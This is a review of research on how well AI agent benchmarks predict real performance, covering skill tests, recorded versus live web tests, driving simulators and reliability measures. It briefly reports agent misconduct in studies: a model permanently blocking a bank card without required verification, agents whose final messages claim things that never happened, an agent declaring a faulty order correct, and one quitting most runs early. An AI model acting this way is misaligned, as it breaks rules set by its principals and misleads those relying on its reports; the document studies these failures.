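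A model's success on new questions, including its success rate, is fairly predictable. But Zhou and colleagues used only questions with a definite answer, excluding tasks that have several valid answers or require long passages of text. The model's answer to one question also had no effect on the next. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, from 2024.

The same ratings show that a component benchmark's name can be a poor guide to the skill it measures. One small reasoning model scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, although both are presented as tests of mathematical reasoning. MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, turned out to depend on finding the relevant details in the text. A developer who chooses an agent's model by its "reasoning" score may therefore be selecting for a different skill.

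### Fifteen models in a simulated bank

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, tested the link between skills and interactive work in more detail. They gave 15 models seven skill scores each, using existing benchmarks:

- understanding a task
- selecting information from a long text
- using knowledge
- integrating material across a long context
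- reasoning
- following exact instructions about the form of an answer
- judging whether its own answer is right

They then examined 1,451 runs of the same models on the Banking tasks of τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench. In these tasks, the agent serves a simulated bank customer and has to follow rules about identity checks and confirmation.

An AI annotator scored seven operations in each run: interpreting the goal, tracking the state of the case, planning, action selection, monitoring progress, recovery and termination. Action selection covers the choice of tool and the details the agent enters. Termination is the decision to continue, stop or transfer the customer. An operation earned 1 if the agent fully met a requirement, 0.5 if it partly met it and 0 if it failed or skipped it, and the averages became scores out of 100. Recovery counted only in runs where the agent had an opportunity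 to respond to an error. The annotator did not know which model it was judging or whether the run had succeeded, but no independent human reviewers checked its labels.

The team then fitted formulas that predict the operation scores from the seven skill scores. Because models from one developer may share training data and methods, the team held out one model family at a time, fitted the formulas on the rest and predicted the held-out family's results. The "capability realization gap" is the observed operation score minus the predicted one. A gap of −10 means that a model scored 10 points lower in the bank than the formulas fitted on other developers' models predicted from its skill scores. The gap is relative to other models, so it could be close to zero even if every model handled customers badly.

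The skill scores improved predictions only a little. Predictions of the overall operation score missed by 4.5 points on average, compared with 5.9 for guessing the average of the other models. The formulas predicted action selection and planning best, and recovery and termination worst. They ranked the models poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.17 between predicted and observed overall scores. For the score on the tasks themselves, the correlation was 0.42, and the average error fell from 8.5 points to 6.9.

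Even this modest success depends on individual models. For the overall operation score, the predictions had 37% less squared error than guessing the average. Recalculating from the published figures, this reduction falls to 13% when MiniMax M3, the weakest model, is left out of the error sum, and rises to 56% when Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model with the largest error, is left out instead. The result also depends on a setting in the formula that Guo and colleagues chose after trying several values on all 15 models. When they chose it using only the training models, the average error rose to 8.0 points, which is worse than guessing the average.

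### Similar skills, different actions

The six models below have average skill scores between 75 and 78, but their behaviour in the bank differed far more than these scores did. The average is only a rough summary because it combines seven very different tests.

| Model | Average of seven skill scores | Action selection | Recovery | Termination | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.3 | 59.6 | 69.4 | 47.9 | +6.3 |
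| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.9 | 39.7 | 40.7 | 31.8 | −13.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 77.2 | 54.7 | 47.5 | 48.3 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.0 | 47.4 | 60.5 | 40.1 | −3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.5 | 54.1 | 37.9 | 44.7 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75.2 | 52.2 | 51.7 | 43.9 | −0.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 scored within 3.4 points of each other on each of the seven skills. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored 23 points higher on the recovery operation, while GPT-5.5 scored higher on action selection and termination (stopping at the right time). Gemini 3.1 Pro has a higher average skill score than Gemini 3.6 Flash but scored lower on all seven operations. All 15 models scored above 60 on interpreting the customer's goal, but none reached 50 on termination.

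Some of these differences are more reliable than others. Guo and colleagues divided the tasks into two groups and calculated the differences separately for each. The rank correlation between the two sets of differences was 0.80 for the overall score, 0.65 for termination and 0.55 for action selection, but 0.01 for recovery. The large difference in recovery between the two GPT models may therefore reflect which errors happened to occur in their runs.

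Gemini 3.1 Pro's shortfall is better supported. The team restored saved conversations, with the bank's database and tools, and let three models continue from the same point. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke a rule at least once in six of 18 tasks, GLM-5.2 in three and Claude Fable 5 in one. In a case about a stolen card, Gemini permanently blocked the card without the required verification in every repetition, even when its instructions told it to identify the applicable requirements first. The other two models avoided this error, but they had not yet protected the card when the test ended after one step. In another case, Gemini correctly raised the cash-withdrawal limit on one account, then raised it on an account that did not qualify. The sample is small and includes cases the team had already inspected, but differences in the earlier conversation cannot explain the results.

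Adding the operation scores to the skill scores reduced the average error in predicting task scores from 6.9 points to 4.6. The improvement shows that the labels captured behaviour relevant to success. However, the operation scores came from the same runs as the task scores, so a developer could not have used them to predict success before running the agent.

### Tool calls and security knowledge

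Albayaydh and colleagues describe a drop in performance over several turns on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which includes both single-turn and multi-turn tests. In a single-turn test, the request usually contains everything the model needs. Over several turns, each call can change what the next one should be, and the model may have to identify missing information. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a separate study in which models tended to invent missing values instead of asking the user for them, a failure that a test cannot detect if it always supplies every value.

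Results on the same component test can also vary with how the model is set up to call functions. On Berkeley tasks that need several functions, models in a dedicated function-calling mode made the wrong number of calls about 77.5 times on average, compared with 21 times when they responded to ordinary prompts. Testing one mode therefore doesn't measure the component that a developer deploys in the other.

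Security tests show a similar drop from knowledge to action. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) combines quizzes on security knowledge with practical exercises. Models scored about 70% on the knowledge questions but 20% to 40% in contests where each side attacks its opponent's services while repairing its own and keeping them running. They succeeded 22% of the time on exercises with robots.

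Those percentages aren't on the same scale, because a model can guess some answers in a multiple-choice quiz, while its result in a contest depends partly on its opponent. The drop shows that a high knowledge score doesn't guarantee success in the exercises, but it doesn't show whether models that know more also attack and defend better. Skill scores could rank models well even with a drop this large. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues at the security company Alias Robotics also found that matching the right scaffold to the right model changed contest results by a factor of up to 2.6, an effect that quiz scores don't measure.

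### Buttons, sliders and whole workflows

Some component tests are much closer to an agent's work than knowledge questions are. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 97 kinds of web-page controls, such as date pickers, menus and sliders. One of the 2,910 tasks shows three similar tables and asks the agent to filter only the invoices by late payment and currency, then apply the filters. A program checks the final state of the page. People needed a median of two steps per task and took 4.8 seconds on average. The agents had up to 20 steps, so their scores include some recovery from errors.

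The best result was 95.2%, for Gemini 3 Flash with a rich set of browser tools. Success depended heavily on how the agent perceived the page. GPT-5 mini completed 83.1% of tasks when it received a screenshot with a text description of the page's elements, but 48.9% when it had only the screenshot and had to click by coordinates. GPT-5.4 scored 81.5% and 83.8% in the same two conditions, so the ranking of the two models reversed. This is hard to reconcile with the additive rule in *Agent psychometrics*, under which a change of setup would affect every model in the same direction. That rule comes from coding tasks, and may hold there but not for web pages. For web agents, at least, a component test may not predict even the ranking of models unless it uses the same interface as the deployed agent.

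The average score also hides which controls agents often fail to operate. Mean success rates across the agents were below 60% for sliders, drag-and-drop lists and the movable dividers between panes, although people finish tasks with these controls in one or two steps. An agent with a high average can still fail regularly on a form that contains a slider.

Guan and colleagues calculate that a workflow with five essential interactions, each 80% reliable, would have a success ceiling of about 33% if errors are independent. Without that assumption, the ceiling is 80%. They did not test how reliability on single interactions relates to success on whole workflows, so the 33% illustrates how errors might combine. Measuring that relationship would require running the same agents, with the same interface, on workflows built from these controls.

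### Few models, and related ones

Fourteen or fifteen models make a small sample, and many of them are related. When Song and colleagues predicted the score of Claude Opus 4.6, their training data still included Claude Opus 4.5. Guo and colleagues removed whole model families and found much weaker rank correlations. The two studies also used different tasks and methods, so comparing them doesn't show how much including related models improved the predictions.

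Similarities between models from the same family can also create misleading patterns. In the banking study, models that were better at following exact formatting instructions were worse at recovering from errors. The correlation was −0.75, but it weakened to −0.42 when the Claude models were excluded. This is not evidence that training a model to ignore formatting instructions would help it recover from errors.

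Larger and better-trained models tend to improve at many things together, which may be why scores on visual puzzles predict performance on code repair. The correlation will last only while these abilities keep improving together. Song and colleagues warn that a developer who knew the 100 questions could train a model on them and raise its predicted score without making it a better agent. They also expect larger prediction errors for models with a new architecture or training method.

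To learn whether improving one step improves the outcome, researchers have to change only that step. Guo and colleagues tried this on saved banking runs from three models. They edited each run by breaking a correct step or fixing a wrong one, then let the agent continue. In 12 of 17 groups of cases, the average task score did not change. Correcting the name of a tool rescued one run but not a repeat of it. Correcting a written plan without changing the agent's next tool call did not change the score. Each group contained fewer than five tasks, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate effects.

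## Recorded-data tests compared with live runs: web agents and self-driving cars

Self-driving car researchers call a recorded-data test open-loop because the recording continues the same way whatever the model chooses. In closed-loop testing, each action changes what the agent meets next, on a real system or in a simulator. Several teams have scored the same agents both ways. For web agents, the share of single steps that matched a recording was usually higher than the share of tasks completed live, but the share of whole tasks that matched was far lower than the live share. For driving models, a small error on recordings was often a poor predictor of whether the model could drive.

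### Mind2Web on stored pages and on live sites

Mind2Web contains 2,350 recorded tasks on 137 websites. The tasks in its test sets take about six to eight actions on average. A step succeeds only if the agent chooses the same page element and operation, including any typed text, as the person who recorded the task. A task succeeds only if every step does. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) notes that task success is therefore measured by comparing annotated steps, not by completing the task in a browser.

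Many agents also receive only part of the stored page, because a separate program first picks out the elements most likely to be correct. If that program leaves out the correct element, the step scores zero whatever the model chooses.

Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, tested the same agents on recordings and on live websites. Their agent, SeeAct, uses a screenshot to describe the next action in words, then picks the matching element from a list. They compared it with GPT-4, which worked from the page's text, and with FLAN-T5-XL, a small model trained on Mind2Web's recordings. In a fourth condition, a person identified the element SeeAct had described, which removed SeeAct's errors in locating it.

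The live test used 90 tasks. The team updated expired dates and replaced tasks that website changes had made impossible. A person watched every live run, stopped harmful actions and decided whether the agent had succeeded.

| Agent | Single steps, recorded | Whole tasks, recorded | Whole tasks, recorded, one wrong step allowed | Whole tasks, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL | 44.5% | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
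| GPT-4 | 29.7% | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct | 36.5% | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct, with a person locating the element | 63.0% | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

The single-step figures are averages over Mind2Web's three test sets. The figures for GPT-4 and for SeeAct with a person's help come from a sample of 90 tasks that was also used in the live test. The other two come from the full test sets. On the 90-task sample, SeeAct without help got 37.9% of steps right.

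The whole-task score on recordings understated every agent's live success. SeeAct completed 34 of the 90 tasks live but matched the recording from start to finish on only three. The single-step scores overstated the live success of FLAN-T5-XL and GPT-4, and they also ranked the agents wrongly. FLAN-T5-XL had the best step score of the three agents that worked without human help, but it completed the fewest tasks on live sites. It completed eight to GPT-4's 12, a difference that could be chance, but SeeAct's lead over it is clear. FLAN-T5-XL had been trained to reproduce the annotators' choices, which probably helped it more on the recordings than on the live web.

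### Valid alternative routes

Zheng and colleagues attribute the low whole-task scores to the many ways of completing a task. The recording contains only one of these, and an agent that takes another is scored as failing. Suppose an agent always completes a seven-step task, but at each step has a 10% chance of choosing a different, equally good action. It will match the whole recording only 48% of the time. If the chance is 40%, it will match less than 3% of the time.

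A live run also lets an agent correct its mistakes. In one example, GPT-4V, the model behind SeeAct, noticed that a form had rejected a phone number because of its format and described how to fix it. The gap between SeeAct's three successes on recorded data and its 34 in live runs therefore reflects both valid alternative actions and recovery from mistakes, and the published figures don't separate the two.

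Making the recorded test more lenient does not make its scores match live results consistently. Zheng and colleagues tried allowing one wrong step per task. The recorded score was then close to the live result for GPT-4, but 15 points too high for FLAN-T5-XL and 26 points too low for SeeAct, so no single correction would convert these recorded scores into live ones.

Recordings also go out of date. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) checked 650 randomly chosen Mind2Web tasks against the current web. For 47% of them, either the task was no longer valid or the recorded route no longer worked. A good score on the recordings of those tasks measures skill at using old versions of the websites.

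*WebCanvas* (2024) tried to keep the convenience of annotations while letting agents act on live sites. For 542 tasks drawn from Mind2Web, its annotators marked key nodes, such as a web address or a page element, that an agent must reach but can reach by any route. The best agent, which used GPT-4-turbo, completed 23.1% of the tasks. Models that were competitive on recordings did not always remain so on live sites. If a website is redesigned, a changed address can make a successful run look like a failure.

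### Why WebVoyager scores fell

The best-known fall in web-agent scores involved live tests, not recorded data. *WebVoyager* (2024) introduced 643 tasks on 15 live websites. People judged the paper's agent from the complete record of each run, and the paper also tried GPT-4V as an automatic judge. The agent completed 57% of the tasks. By early 2025, several developers were reporting close to 90%.

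Xue and colleagues doubted the scores reported for web agents on WebVoyager and built Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live sites. At least two people judged every run. OpenAI's Operator had a reported score of 87% on WebVoyager but completed 61.3% of the new tasks. Browser Use, an open-source agent, fell from 89% to 30.0%, and Agent-E fell from 73.2% to 28.0%. Both sets use live sites, so the drops must come from differences in the tasks, the judging or the test conditions.

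Much of the fall in scores from WebVoyager to Online-Mind2Web is explained by WebVoyager's easier tasks. Xue and colleagues built a deliberately simple agent that typed a query into Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. A lenient automated grader can't explain Agent-E's 45-point fall, because people judged its results on both sets. An agent in *Back to Basics* likewise scored 60.3% on all of WebVoyager and 25.7% on all of Online-Mind2Web. The newer test, Online-Mind2Web, also had stricter rules, since Xue and colleagues told agents to start from a given website and not to use Google.

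Lenient judging also helped raise Browser Use's score. Its developers first had a program judge the runs, then had people recheck only those the program had not passed, so the corrections could only raise the score. They also left out 55 tasks they considered impossible. Such exclusions can raise a score considerably. When *Back to Basics* dropped 107 WebVoyager tasks, its agent's score rose from 60.3% to 69.2%.

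By a rough calculation, lenient judging and excluded tasks explain at most 34 points of Browser Use's 59-point fall. On Online-Mind2Web, WebVoyager's automatic judge disagreed with people on 29% of the agent's runs. If the developers' judging program had erred as often on the original tasks, always in the agent's favour, and the agent would have failed all 55 excluded tasks, its true score on the full set would still have been about 55%. That is 25 points above its Online-Mind2Web result, so harder tasks and stricter conditions account for at least 25 points of the fall.

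Operator's case is harder to settle. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 535 revised WebVoyager tasks, with two people reviewing each result, and found a success rate of 68.6%. That would mean Operator lost 18 of the 26 points on WebVoyager's own set of websites. But the revision changed the tasks as well as the judging. It required the agent to finish on a named website, and it replaced about 15% of the original tasks, easy ones that a model could often answer from memory or with a simple search. Akkil and several co-authors also work for Emergence AI, which makes Agent-E, a competitor of Operator.

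Operator's results by difficulty suggest that harder tasks help explain why it scored lower on Online-Mind2Web than on WebVoyager. On the 83 Online-Mind2Web tasks that take a person five steps or fewer, human judges passed 83.1% of its runs, close to the 87% that OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. Across all six agents that Xue and colleagues tested, average success fell by 32 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15 from medium to hard.

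### Live-site scores in 2026

Scores have since risen. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported a score of 92.8% for GPT-5.4 on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 70.9% for the agent mode of its ChatGPT Atlas browser. Steel.dev, a browser company, lists a top score of 97.0% in its *Browser Agent Leaderboards*, for a commercial version of Browser Use.

When scores are this high, the judge must be accurate, because an error of a few points is as large as the differences between agents. Xue and colleagues' automatic judge, WebJudge, rated all six of their agents higher than people did when it ran on GPT-4o and lower when it ran on o4-mini. The OSU NLP Group, which maintains the test, keeps separate leaderboards for human and automatic judging. It also tells developers not to show the judge an agent's final message, which may describe things that never happened. A newer judge in *WebRetriever*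 (2026) agreed with people on 97% of runs by three older agents, compared with 87% for the best version of WebJudge.

The scaffold matters as well. On *Online Mind2Web*, a Princeton leaderboard whose team runs the agents itself, the best result is 42.3%, for GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold. Another entry with the same model scored 32.0%. The team has stopped adding new models, so the list is not current. These results suggest that the 50-point gap between GPT-5's best score there and GPT-5.4's score in OpenAI's announcement reflects the scaffold and the testing as well as the model.

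Online-Mind2Web tasks mostly involve finding and filtering information, while ClawBench tasks end with an order, a booking or a submitted form. GPT-5.4 passed only 6.5% of the ClawBench tasks. That is far below 92.8%, but the gap is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability. GPT-5.4 quit 85 of its 153 runs early and made a median of four tool calls per run. It may have been unusually cautious or badly matched to OpenClaw, the scaffold Zhang and colleagues used for all their models. They acknowledge that another scaffold might give different results.

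The failures of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model in that test, better illustrate the difficulties that live sites add. Zhang and colleagues read 26 of them. Bot defences contributed to eight. In seven, the agent did all the preparation but never pressed the final button, and in five it got stuck logging in or signing up. In four it chose the wrong version of a product. One agent filled a food-delivery basket and declared the contents correct, but its order request lacked the basket's ID, so no order would have gone through. A test that compares an agent's clicks with a recording could not reveal this fault.

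Another agent, GLM-5, had to apply for a flat on the property site Zillow. A bot check blocked it, so it switched to a different rental site and never submitted an application. A human judge would reject this switch too, because the user had named the site. Someone therefore has to decide which parts of a request are fixed before a test can accept alternatives.

ClawBench has 153 tasks, 68 of which no model solved, although a person had completed every one of them while recording a reference run, in a median time of under four and a half minutes. According to NAIL Group's *ClawBench Leaderboard*, a second version of the test, with 130 tasks, scores an agent first for sending a final request of the right kind and then for sending the right contents. In May 2026, the leading agent, GLM-5.1, sent the right kind of request in 48.5% of runs, but only 18.5% of runs also passed the judge's check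 of the contents.

Those models are older than the ones people use now. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones in November on 77 tasks that require live web research and end in a finished piece of work, such as a travel plan, a product comparison or a file. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the best result, each passing 42 of the 77 tasks (55%). GPT-6 Sol passed 30% at its lowest effort setting and 45% at its highest. These tasks don't involve placing an order, so the scores are weak evidence of how the same models would do on ClawBench.

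EverydayBench also measured how quickly correct work goes out of date. Huang and colleagues re-judged one set of saved outputs against the current versions of the pages it cited. The average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and to 61.4% after 30. When they had agents redo the tasks a month later, scores showed no such decline. The drop came from outdated answers rather than harder tasks, and a test on frozen pages would not have shown it.

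### Recorded error and actual driving

Self-driving researchers encountered the same problem earlier and measured it more precisely. They can record an expert's drives, show a model each camera image, and compare the model's steering with the expert's.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 neural networks to steer a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. The networks differed in design, training method and amount of training data, which ranged from 12 minutes of driving to 80 hours. The expert's program controlled the throttle and brakes. At several stages of training, the team measured each network's steering error on recorded drives and then had it drive 25 routes among other cars and pedestrians.

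The main analysis used a town and weather that the networks had not seen in training. With recordings from a single forward-facing camera, the correlation between steering error and the share of routes completed had a strength of 0.39, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Codevilla and colleagues had excluded the half of the networks with the worst scores on recorded data. Narrowing the range usually weakens a correlation, so the figure would probably be higher for all the networks. But the narrower range is the right one for choosing between good candidates, which is mostly how developers use such tests.

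Two of the networks had similar average errors, but one crashed on every route, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its routes. Their steering on the recording was similar except for one large error during a turn by the network that crashed. On a recording, such an error lasts a moment and the next image shows the car safely in its lane, but in the simulator it takes the car off the road.

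Later work on two large driving datasets, nuScenes and nuPlan, found that simple models can do well on recordings. On nuScenes, Zhai and colleagues showed in 2023 that a small network could predict the expert driver's path about as accurately as elaborate vision systems, using only the car's recent motion and a general command such as "turn left". It received no camera images, so it could not have stopped for a pedestrian. Most of the recorded driving was straight ahead, so continuing as before was usually right. On nuPlan, Dauner and colleagues found in the same year that a simple learned planner excelled at predicting the recorded path but drove poorly in simulation, while a planner that followed hand-written rules drove well but predicted the path poorly.

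The rule-following planner is marked down for the same reason as a web agent that takes a valid alternative route. It can drive safely while leaving a different gap or braking at a different moment from the human driver, but a test against the recording counts each difference as an error.

### Offline measures that tracked driving better

Codevilla and colleagues improved the recorded test most by changing the data. When the recordings included disturbances to the steering, followed by the expert's corrections, the correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.54. Adding images from two side cameras, pointed 30 degrees left and right, raised it to 0.77. A side camera shows roughly what the driver would see if the car were pointing the wrong way, so the test now measured whether the network could steer back. Ordinary recordings leave out these situations, and this distribution shift makes errors more harmful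 in a closed loop.

Changing the error measure also raised the correlation, even with a single camera. Averaging the absolute steering errors instead of the usual squared errors raised it to 0.61. Two measures that ignored small deviations did slightly better. The correlation was 0.65 for a measure that recorded only whether the network chose left, right or straight on, and 0.64 for one that counted how often the error exceeded a set fraction of the correct steering angle. Ignoring small deviations makes sense because they seldom affect a drive, while turning the wrong way can end it. Giving more weight to errors at high speed, or adding up errors over successive moments, brought no further improvement.

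A developer would have picked different networks depending on the measure used. Codevilla and colleagues compared the options for six design decisions in each of two towns, for a total of 12 choices. Choosing by squared error would have picked the best-driving option in six of them, compared with about four for choosing at random. Choosing by the measure that counted relatively large errors would have picked it in 10.

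Average accuracy can also hide poor performance at the moments that determine whether a drive succeeds. Codevilla and colleagues examined how well three existing models predicted, from dashboard recordings of real roads, whether the driver would accelerate, brake, turn left or turn right. Overall accuracy ranged only from 78% to 83%, and all three models scored about 90% when the road was straight. In turns, accuracy ranged from 32% to 51%. These models never drove on real roads, so the figures don't show which would drive best.

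An improved measure may not work as well elsewhere. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) repeated the comparison in simulation without limiting it to steering, and rated the quality of each drive as well as its completion. The three-way choice of direction, the best single-camera measure in 2018, had a correlation of only 0.22 with driving quality, and the measure of relatively large errors had 0.56. Both did worse than a common measure, the distance between the endpoints of the predicted and recorded paths. A new measure that gives more weight to errors where the model is uncertain had the highest correlation, 0.69, which still leaves about half of the variation in driving quality unexplained.

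Recorded scores predicted driving quality better when they tested only one part of a driving system. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) put 16 programs for detecting nearby objects into the same simulated car and let it drive 36 routes. Every recorded measure of detection correlated highly with driving quality, and standard accuracy measures correlated more strongly than ones designed around the needs of the car's route planner. The planner and controls stayed the same throughout, so only the detector could cause differences in driving, which probably explains much of the agreement. The paper recommends recorded scores for rough comparisons and quick tests of ideas.

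Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators. Codevilla and colleagues expected the link between error on recorded data and driving performance to be weak on real roads too, though the exact correlations might differ. For web agents, the nearest equivalent of a side camera would be a stored page that someone reaches by mistake, such as a railway booking with the wrong date already entered.

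## Experiments that change one feature of the environment

A recorded page differs from a live website in many ways, so it is hard to tell why scores on the two differ. Researchers can isolate a cause by keeping the agent and the tasks the same and changing one condition, such as the number of files in the workspace or the share of tool calls that fail. In one such experiment, agents scored about nine percentage points lower when their workspace was cluttered with a whole company's material. Changing the scaffold or computing budget has moved scores by more than that, often upwards.

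### Hand-picked files and a whole company

Most tests of office work give the agent a folder assembled for the task, but an employee has to find the relevant documents among everything else the company keeps. To measure the difference, *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from records donated by a real one, including permissions and past events, before adding any tasks. Two industry experts then turned eight events from the company's history into tasks, such as auditing a change of supplier. For each task, each expert also picked files for a small folder, as a benchmark designer would. These folders held 7 to 11 items, while an employee in some jobs could see 775 files.

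Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each task eight times, four times with everything the employee could see and four times with an expert's folder. The request, the marking criteria and the computing budget stayed the same. Agents met 76.7% of the criteria with the folders and 68.0% with the employee's full access. With only eight tasks, the 95% confidence interval for this 8.7-point difference is wide, from 1.0 to 15.6 points. The percentages count individual criteria, and tasks had nine on average, so the share of runs that met every criterion was probably much lower in both conditions.

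The agents lost most of these points while searching. They opened 28.6 files and records per run in the full company, compared with 15.2 with the folders, and first reached sufficient evidence after 12.1 tool calls instead of 7.8. They read sufficient evidence for 72.8% of the criteria in the full company and 90.4% with the folders. When they had read sufficient evidence for a criterion, they met it about equally often, 84.2% of the time in the full company and 82.7% with the folders. Hua and Lian calculate that agents in the full company would have met 78.4% of all criteria if they had found the evidence as often as they did with the folders, which would eliminate the difference. This assumes that the evidence they missed was as easy to use as the evidence they found.

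On one task, however, agents defending a validation study did 13 points worse with the folders, although they found the listed evidence just as often. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts had left out related records that helped to explain that evidence. One expert's first folder for a different task lacked a file that all 14 criteria depended on, and only a check before the experiment revealed the mistake. Tidying a test environment can therefore make a task harder, or even impossible. Switching between the two experts' folders for the same task changed the pass rate by 6.6 points on average, almost as much as the clutter did.

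The folders also narrowed the gap between the two best agents. Claude Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points in the full company but by only 7.7 with the folders, perhaps because Opus was better at searching and the folders left little to search. GPT-5.6 Sol fits this explanation less well. The folders increased its access to evidence more than either rival's, but its pass rate rose by only 6.9 points.

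### Misleading options

The experts' folders left out about 99% of the files, including both irrelevant and misleading ones. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) changed only how misleading the material was. Its agents fill gaps in a plan, such as a weekly course timetable, by choosing from 25 candidates for each gap. Some wrong candidates break a rule for that gap, such as a maximum price, so the agent can rule them out at once. Others, called decoys, satisfy the rules for the gap but push the whole plan over a limit, such as total cost.

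The scores of three Qwen3.5 models fell steadily as decoys replaced the obviously wrong candidates, with 15 gaps to fill and the total number of candidates fixed. Plausible wrong options therefore lower scores even when there is no extra material to search. An office equivalent might be an outdated price list that looks current. Hua and Lian found that agents did equally well once they had read the evidence, but this may not hold in a company with many such files.

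### Failed tool calls

Yang and colleagues also tested unreliable tools by randomly rejecting 0%, 10% or 30% of tool calls. The agent's performance fell noticeably at 10% and further at 30%. The drop was largest on tasks with many gaps or many decoys, and the paper reports no level of length or difficulty that was unaffected. It gives results for each level but no average loss. The test covered only one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and one of the benchmark's six subjects, course timetables. The benchmark's standard set contains a single timetable for each combination of length and difficulty, so if this test used the same set, the results for individual combinations could easily be due to chance.

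Retries alone probably don't explain the fall. If an agent repeats every rejected call until it works, a 30% rejection rate means making about 1.4 times as many calls. This model took an average of 156 steps per task across all six subjects, and the limit was 600, so most tasks left enough steps for the retries. The agent may have misread rejections or lost its place in the longer history. The tasks also limit how often the agent can query candidates and check its plan. If rejected calls counted towards those limits, even an agent that retried every rejected call would have lost information.

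In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models on GAIA and τ-bench's airline tasks, and injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of calls. Most of the models kept nearly all of their accuracy. This doesn't conflict with the result from rejecting 10% or 30% of calls, because this test was much milder. The software retried each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail in only 10.5% of cases (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent had to deal with a lasting failure in about 2% of its calls.

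### Reworded requests

The Princeton team made two other changes separately. It altered the format of data and tools, such as writing times as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00", and it had GPT-4o reword requests the way hurried people type, with abbreviations, typos and incomplete sentences. In the results on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the 15 agents kept on average 97% of their accuracy with faults, 95% with changed formats and 86% with reworded requests. Each agent's figure is capped at 100%, so chance gains can't offset chance losses, and the two smaller losses may be partly noise.

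Rewording tasks hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, whereas an agent that reads a research question slightly differently may start a different web search. GAIA also requires an exact short answer, so a correct agent could be marked wrong if the rewording made the requested format less clear. Either way, a benchmark with one careful wording per task will probably overstate success with real users.

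### The same task several times

τ-bench measures how much an agent's results vary when nothing in the environment changes by having the agent serve the same simulated customer repeatedly, with the same goal and database. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, pass^k for that task is the share of groups of k runs in which every run succeeded, C(c,k)/C(n,k). With six successes in eight runs, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%, and pass^8 is zero. The benchmark averages pass^k over all tasks. According to the newsletter article *build for reliability*, the best agents on τ-bench scored below 25% when all eight runs had to succeed.

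Suppose a shop's agent handles 100 kinds of request. It always succeeds on 30 of them, never on 10, and half the time on the other 60, so its average success rate is 60%. Eight attempts at one of those 60 kinds almost always include both a success and a failure, so the agent's pass@8 (at least one success) is about 90% and its pass^8 (eight successes) is about 30%.

The shop should use pass^8, because each customer gets only one attempt. By that measure, it can safely leave 30% of the kinds of request to the agent. Pass@8 may matter more to an attacker. If the 100 kinds of request were 100 computer systems, and failed attempts had no consequences, the same agent would break into about 90 of them within eight attempts each.

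Results from current models show the same pattern. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or replying to a clinic, in workspaces full of old emails, receipts and conflicting records. An agent passes only if it meets every criterion for correctness and safety. The first version, in November, covered 53,100 attempts, and a December revision covers 84,600, with 19 models in five scaffolds. On average, agents passed 42.9% of attempts. In groups of three attempts, they passed at least once 59.9% of the time and all three times 26.5% of the time.

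GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall, passed 62.5% of single attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have passed at least once in 95% of the groups of three attempts and all three times in 24%. The actual figures were 75.1% and 48.8%, so more attempts made a difference only in the roughly one quarter of groups where it passed some attempts and failed others.

These figures also depend on a strict standard. In the restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right place, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed solely because the agent did not name all the required source files, although the user had asked for the files behind the decision. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that 51% of failures in the November version involved omitted information, and that the agent had already collected it in 87% of those cases. An agent that gets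 better at searching will therefore still fail many of ShellBench's tasks unless it also reports what it finds. In Hua and Lian's full company, by contrast, agents had not read the necessary evidence in most failures.

### Consistency is not the same as success

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from success. If an agent's success rate on a task is p, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The team has corrected an earlier version of the formula that mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results.

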